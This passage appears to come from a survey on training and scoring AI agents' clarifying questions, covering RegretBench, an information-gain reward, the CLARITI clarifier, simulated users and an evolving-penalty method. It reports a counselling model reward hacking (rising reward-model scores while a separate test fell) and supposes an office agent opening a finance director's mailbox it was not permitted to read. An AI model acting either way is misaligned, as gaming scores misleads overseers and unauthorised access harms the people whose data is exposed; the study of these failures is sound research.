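Another experiment, on document editing, varied whether the reward took later turns into account. One version kept the same kinds of credit and penalty but scored each reply without simulating the rest of the conversation. The versions that simulated later turns led to better documents, shorter conversations and higher interactivity ratings. This is close to the controlled comparison that the evidence on preference training lacks. But the judge rated interactivity rather than counting questions, so the result doesn't show that ignoring later turns had suppressed questions.

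#### Regret over the whole conversation

The same approach can measure how well existing models ask. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, built a test called RegretBench from ambiguous factual questions and shopping requests. Each request has several possible meanings, and a simulated user has one of them in mind. The score for a conversation is

*R* = *U* − *C* − *P*.

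*U* is 1 if the model reaches the right meaning and 0 otherwise. *C* is a deduction for every token the model writes. *P* is the sum of penalties for faults such as asking about something irrelevant or asking more questions after the meaning is clear.

Regret is the gap between the model's average score and that of a reference planner, a program that knows the possible meanings and which questions would separate them. The researchers then divide this gap by the amount the planner gains over answering immediately. A result of 0 means that the model did as well as the planner, and 1 means that it did no better than if it had answered straight away. These are four of the results on factual questions:

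| Model | Right meaning | Turns spent asking | Score | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.4 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.2 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 71.1% | 1.1 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.1 | 0.44 | 0.97 |

GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout found the right meaning about equally often, but the penalty for Scout's questions cancelled nearly all of their value. Gemini had the lowest normalised regret of any model tested, yet it gained less than half as much from asking as the planner did. On shopping requests, none of the three models tested did noticeably better than answering immediately. Llama 4 Maverick had a normalised regret of 0.99, Qwen 1.07 and Grok 4.1 Fast 2.01.

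RegretBench's penalty for asking questions doesn't measure the user's time, because it leaves out the user's replies and depends heavily on how much the model writes. The penalty per questioning turn was about 1.1 for K2-Think V2 and about 0.1 for Scout, so K2-Think's very poor score of −4.24 comes mostly from the length of its output, not from how often it interrupted the user.

RegretBench also treats every meaning of a request as equally likely. In the football example, naming Ronaldo satisfies two thirds of users. Equal weights would lower that to half and raise the most a question could add from a third to a half. Ta and colleagues removed requests with one overwhelmingly likely meaning, but those are the requests on which a model should learn not to ask.

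### Crediting the question itself

Scoring an agent's questions by outcome takes a lot of compute. To score one set of questions about a programming task, a developer might have to run the agent for 30 steps and then test its code, and the result would not show which question had helped. Two methods from 2026 score the questions directly.

The first measures how much the user's answer tells the model about the goal. The reward in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* is

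*R* = (1/*L*) × [log P(*G*\* | *x*, *Q*, *A*) − log P(*G*\* | *x*)].

*G*\* is a written description of the user's true goal, *L* is its length in tokens, *x* is the conversation so far, *Q* is the question, and *A* is the answer. The reward is the increase in the log probability that the model assigns to the true goal. If the model asks nothing, the probability stays the same, so the reward is zero.

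In the earlier example, 60% of users mean A by the request and 40% mean B. If the goal is a single token, a question that settles which one the user means raises the probability of the true goal from 0.6 to 1 for the first group, a log-probability gain of 0.51, and from 0.4 to 1 for the second, a gain of 0.92. The average reward is 0.67. The reward for a question about an irrelevant detail is zero, and it can be negative if the answer leads the model to assign the true goal a lower probability.

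With this training, a small clarifier raised the average success of the five agents from 23.6% to 27.3%, while asking 1.2 questions per task. The researchers also tried using a language model's rating of each question's quality as the reward. With one of the agents, this cut success from 15.4% to 13.2%, while the information reward raised it to 17.8%. Most of the difference between the two rewards came from about five of the 50 airline tasks, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

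The information reward doesn't subtract anything for the user's time, so a question that helps only slightly still scores higher than asking nothing. It also gives full credit for asking about a fact in a file the agent hasn't opened yet, although reading the file might have been better. Developers can calculate the reward only when they already know the user's goal, which limits it to simulated tasks and similar training data.

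#### Questions that a user can answer

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) address another kind of waste, questions that the user can't answer. A person who reports a bug can usually copy out an error message but may have no idea in what order the program runs its internal components. Their clarifier, CLARITI, has 8 billion parameters and asks all its questions before a coding agent starts work. Its reward is the average of four scores:

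- **Non-redundancy:** the share of questions that the request doesn't already answer.
- **Diversity:** the share that are neither repetitive nor so generic that they would suit any request.
- **Answerability:** the share whose answers appear in the complete version of the request.
- **Relevance:** the average importance of the information the questions ask for.

A set of questions that scores below 0.5 on either of the first two measures gets no reward, so the model can't earn easy credit for answerability by asking about things the user has already said. To set the weights for relevance, the researchers removed different kinds of information from programming tasks and estimated how much each kind affected success. Error messages got a weight of 0.34, and the behaviour the user expected got 0.105.

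They tested the clarifiers on 250 incomplete issues:

| Clarifier | Issues solved | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| None, with the complete issue | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI solved about as many issues as GPT-5 (three more) but asked 41% fewer questions. It recovered three quarters of the success lost to missing information. Of its questions, 26% were about errors, compared with 10% for GPT-5. On one issue where GPT-5 asked only about things the user could not have known, CLARITI asked no questions.

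Both models still wasted many questions. Only about 37% of each model's questions had an answer in the complete issue, so a user could have answered about one of CLARITI's three questions and two of GPT-5's five.

Removing answerability from the reward cut success to 24.4%, barely above the rate with no clarifier. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by cluttering the agent's context. But the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%, and GPT-5 Nano solved 29.6% of issues with a similar share, so something else must have contributed to the drop.

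### Why a flat bonus fails

In both studies, asking more questions eventually stopped helping. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that success levelled off as clarifiers asked more, while the share of answerable questions fell. In the customer-service tests, raising the limit on questions to a moderate level increased average success from about 15% to over 21%. At higher limits, success levelled off or fell.

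A developer who gave every question the same bonus would ignore this pattern. In the earlier payoff example, each interruption subtracts 0.05. With a bonus of 0.1, a needless question gains a net 0.05, and ten of them gain 0.5, nearly as much as the 0.6 that a guess is worth on average. With a bonus of 0.03, a needless question loses a net 0.02, the same as with a penalty of 0.02 and no bonus. A flat bonus therefore either rewards needless questions or has the same effect as a smaller penalty.

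Whether the score counts questions or turns also matters. Suppose a developer adds 0.04 to the score for each question but subtracts 0.05 for each turn. A reply with one question lowers the score by 0.01, while a reply with five raises it by 0.15, so the model learns to put as many questions as possible into each message.

CLARITI's reward avoids this problem because it averages over the questions. Five equally good questions earn the same score as one, and an extra question raises the score only if it is better than the average of the others. The labels that reweight credit within a run, described in connection with self-locking, also give no bonus for asking more questions.

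A score can encourage too many questions even if nobody intends to reward them. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reply to people in counselling, using a reward model that had learned from clinical psychologists' preferences. Reward hacking means raising a score without improving what it is supposed to measure. During training, the reward model's scores kept rising, but the counselling model's result on a separate counselling test peaked at 3.69 out of 6 and then fell to 3.37.

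To counter this, the researchers had another language model read a sample of replies every five training steps and describe any bad habits that the reward model seemed to favour. Each habit became a penalty:

*r* = *r*\_RM − 0.5 × (number of penalties that apply).

Here *r*\_RM is the reward model's score. One early penalty targeted replies that asked two or more separate questions. With all the penalties in place, the counselling test ended at 3.80.

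A similar penalty emerged when the model held conversations of up to four replies with a simulated patient. One example of the fault was a specific question immediately followed by "how does that land?" Wu and colleagues propose looking ahead as the remedy, but the longer conversations did not solve the problem because Baldo and colleagues averaged the reward model's scores for the individual replies. The score still did not depend on whether the patient's answers led to anything useful.

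This is weaker evidence about questions than it appears, because the instructions to the model that wrote the penalties gave stacked questions as an example of what to look for. The improvement also came from 20 penalties together, most of which had nothing to do with the number of questions. The penalty for stacked questions didn't apply to replies with one question, so the method discouraged overloading the patient but didn't discourage asking in general.

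The result complicates the argument that comparing single replies makes models avoid questions. In counselling, a good reply is often a question, and a reward model trained on such replies can learn to score questions too highly. Whether the bias is for or against questions probably depends on what raters expect from a reply in a given setting.

### Users who answer too readily

All four question-scoring methods use simulated users in training or testing, and these tend to be better informed and more patient than real people. CLARITI's simulated user answered from the complete issue. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that a real user may know either less or more than that.

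A simulated user that is too helpful can also train a model to ask bad questions, as the simulator that volunteered extra details did. The remedy in that study was a stricter simulator, which revealed information only in reply to a specific and relevant question. But a strict simulator can discourage good questions. A model trained with it would learn not to ask "Is there anything else I should know?", even though a real person might give a very useful answer.

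RegretBench gives some idea of how much the user's behaviour matters. Ta and colleagues tested Qwen 3.5 Flash with three kinds of simulated user:

| Simulated user | Right meaning | Turns spent asking | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 71.1% | 1.1 | 0.75 |
| Vague | 67.1% | 2.0 | 0.96 |
| Contradictory | 67.1% | 2.3 | 1.00 |

With the contradictory user, Qwen asked more than twice as many questions and did no better than if it had answered immediately. A developer who tested it only with cooperative users would overestimate the value of its questions. Llama 4 Maverick was less affected, with regret rising from 0.74 to 0.85. The researchers invented these user personalities for the test and still plan to check them against real people.

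How often users reply affects what a model should learn. In the payoff example, asking is worth 0.93 when the simulated user answers 95% of the time, compared with 0.80 for looking. If the user answers a fraction *a* of the time, asking is worth 0.55 + 0.4*a*, which is below 0.80 whenever *a* is less than 0.625. A model trained with the 95% user would therefore ask too soon if half of real users ignored its questions. Looking first and asking only when the search fails is safer, because it is worth 0.965 with the 95% user and still 0.875 when only half reply.

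Pranav M R and colleagues' experiment with impatient users suggests that developers can train some of this caution by varying whether the simulated user replies, though developers would need real data to choose a realistic reply rate. The CollabLLM study is useful evidence because its model learned from simulated users and still helped real ones. But its participants had agreed to write a document with an assistant, and such people are more likely than most to answer its questions.

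### Access is missing from the scores

None of these four methods scores whether an agent uses data or permissions it was not given. CollabLLM and RegretBench deal with conversations, in which the model has no restricted files to open. The other two train a separate clarifier and base the reward only on its questions, not on the agent's actions.

This omission could matter if developers applied the methods to agents with broader tool access. Suppose the office agent from the earlier example opens the finance director's mailbox and finds out how she treats returned goods. If it then asks the manager about returns, it learns nothing new from the answer, so the information reward is about zero. The question counts as needless because the reward doesn't distinguish between what the agent learned from the user and what it learned from a source it had no right to open.

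Penalizing questions makes the problem worse if opening a restricted source carries no penalty, as the payoff example with the simulated user showed. RegretBench's formula could easily include one, since *P* is already a sum of penalties for particular events. For the information reward, developers would have to count only information from permitted sources as what the model knew before the question, so that the agent still earned credit for asking the manager after it had read the mailbox. Both changes require the environment to record which sources the agent opened and which of them the task allowed, as AM-Bench does.
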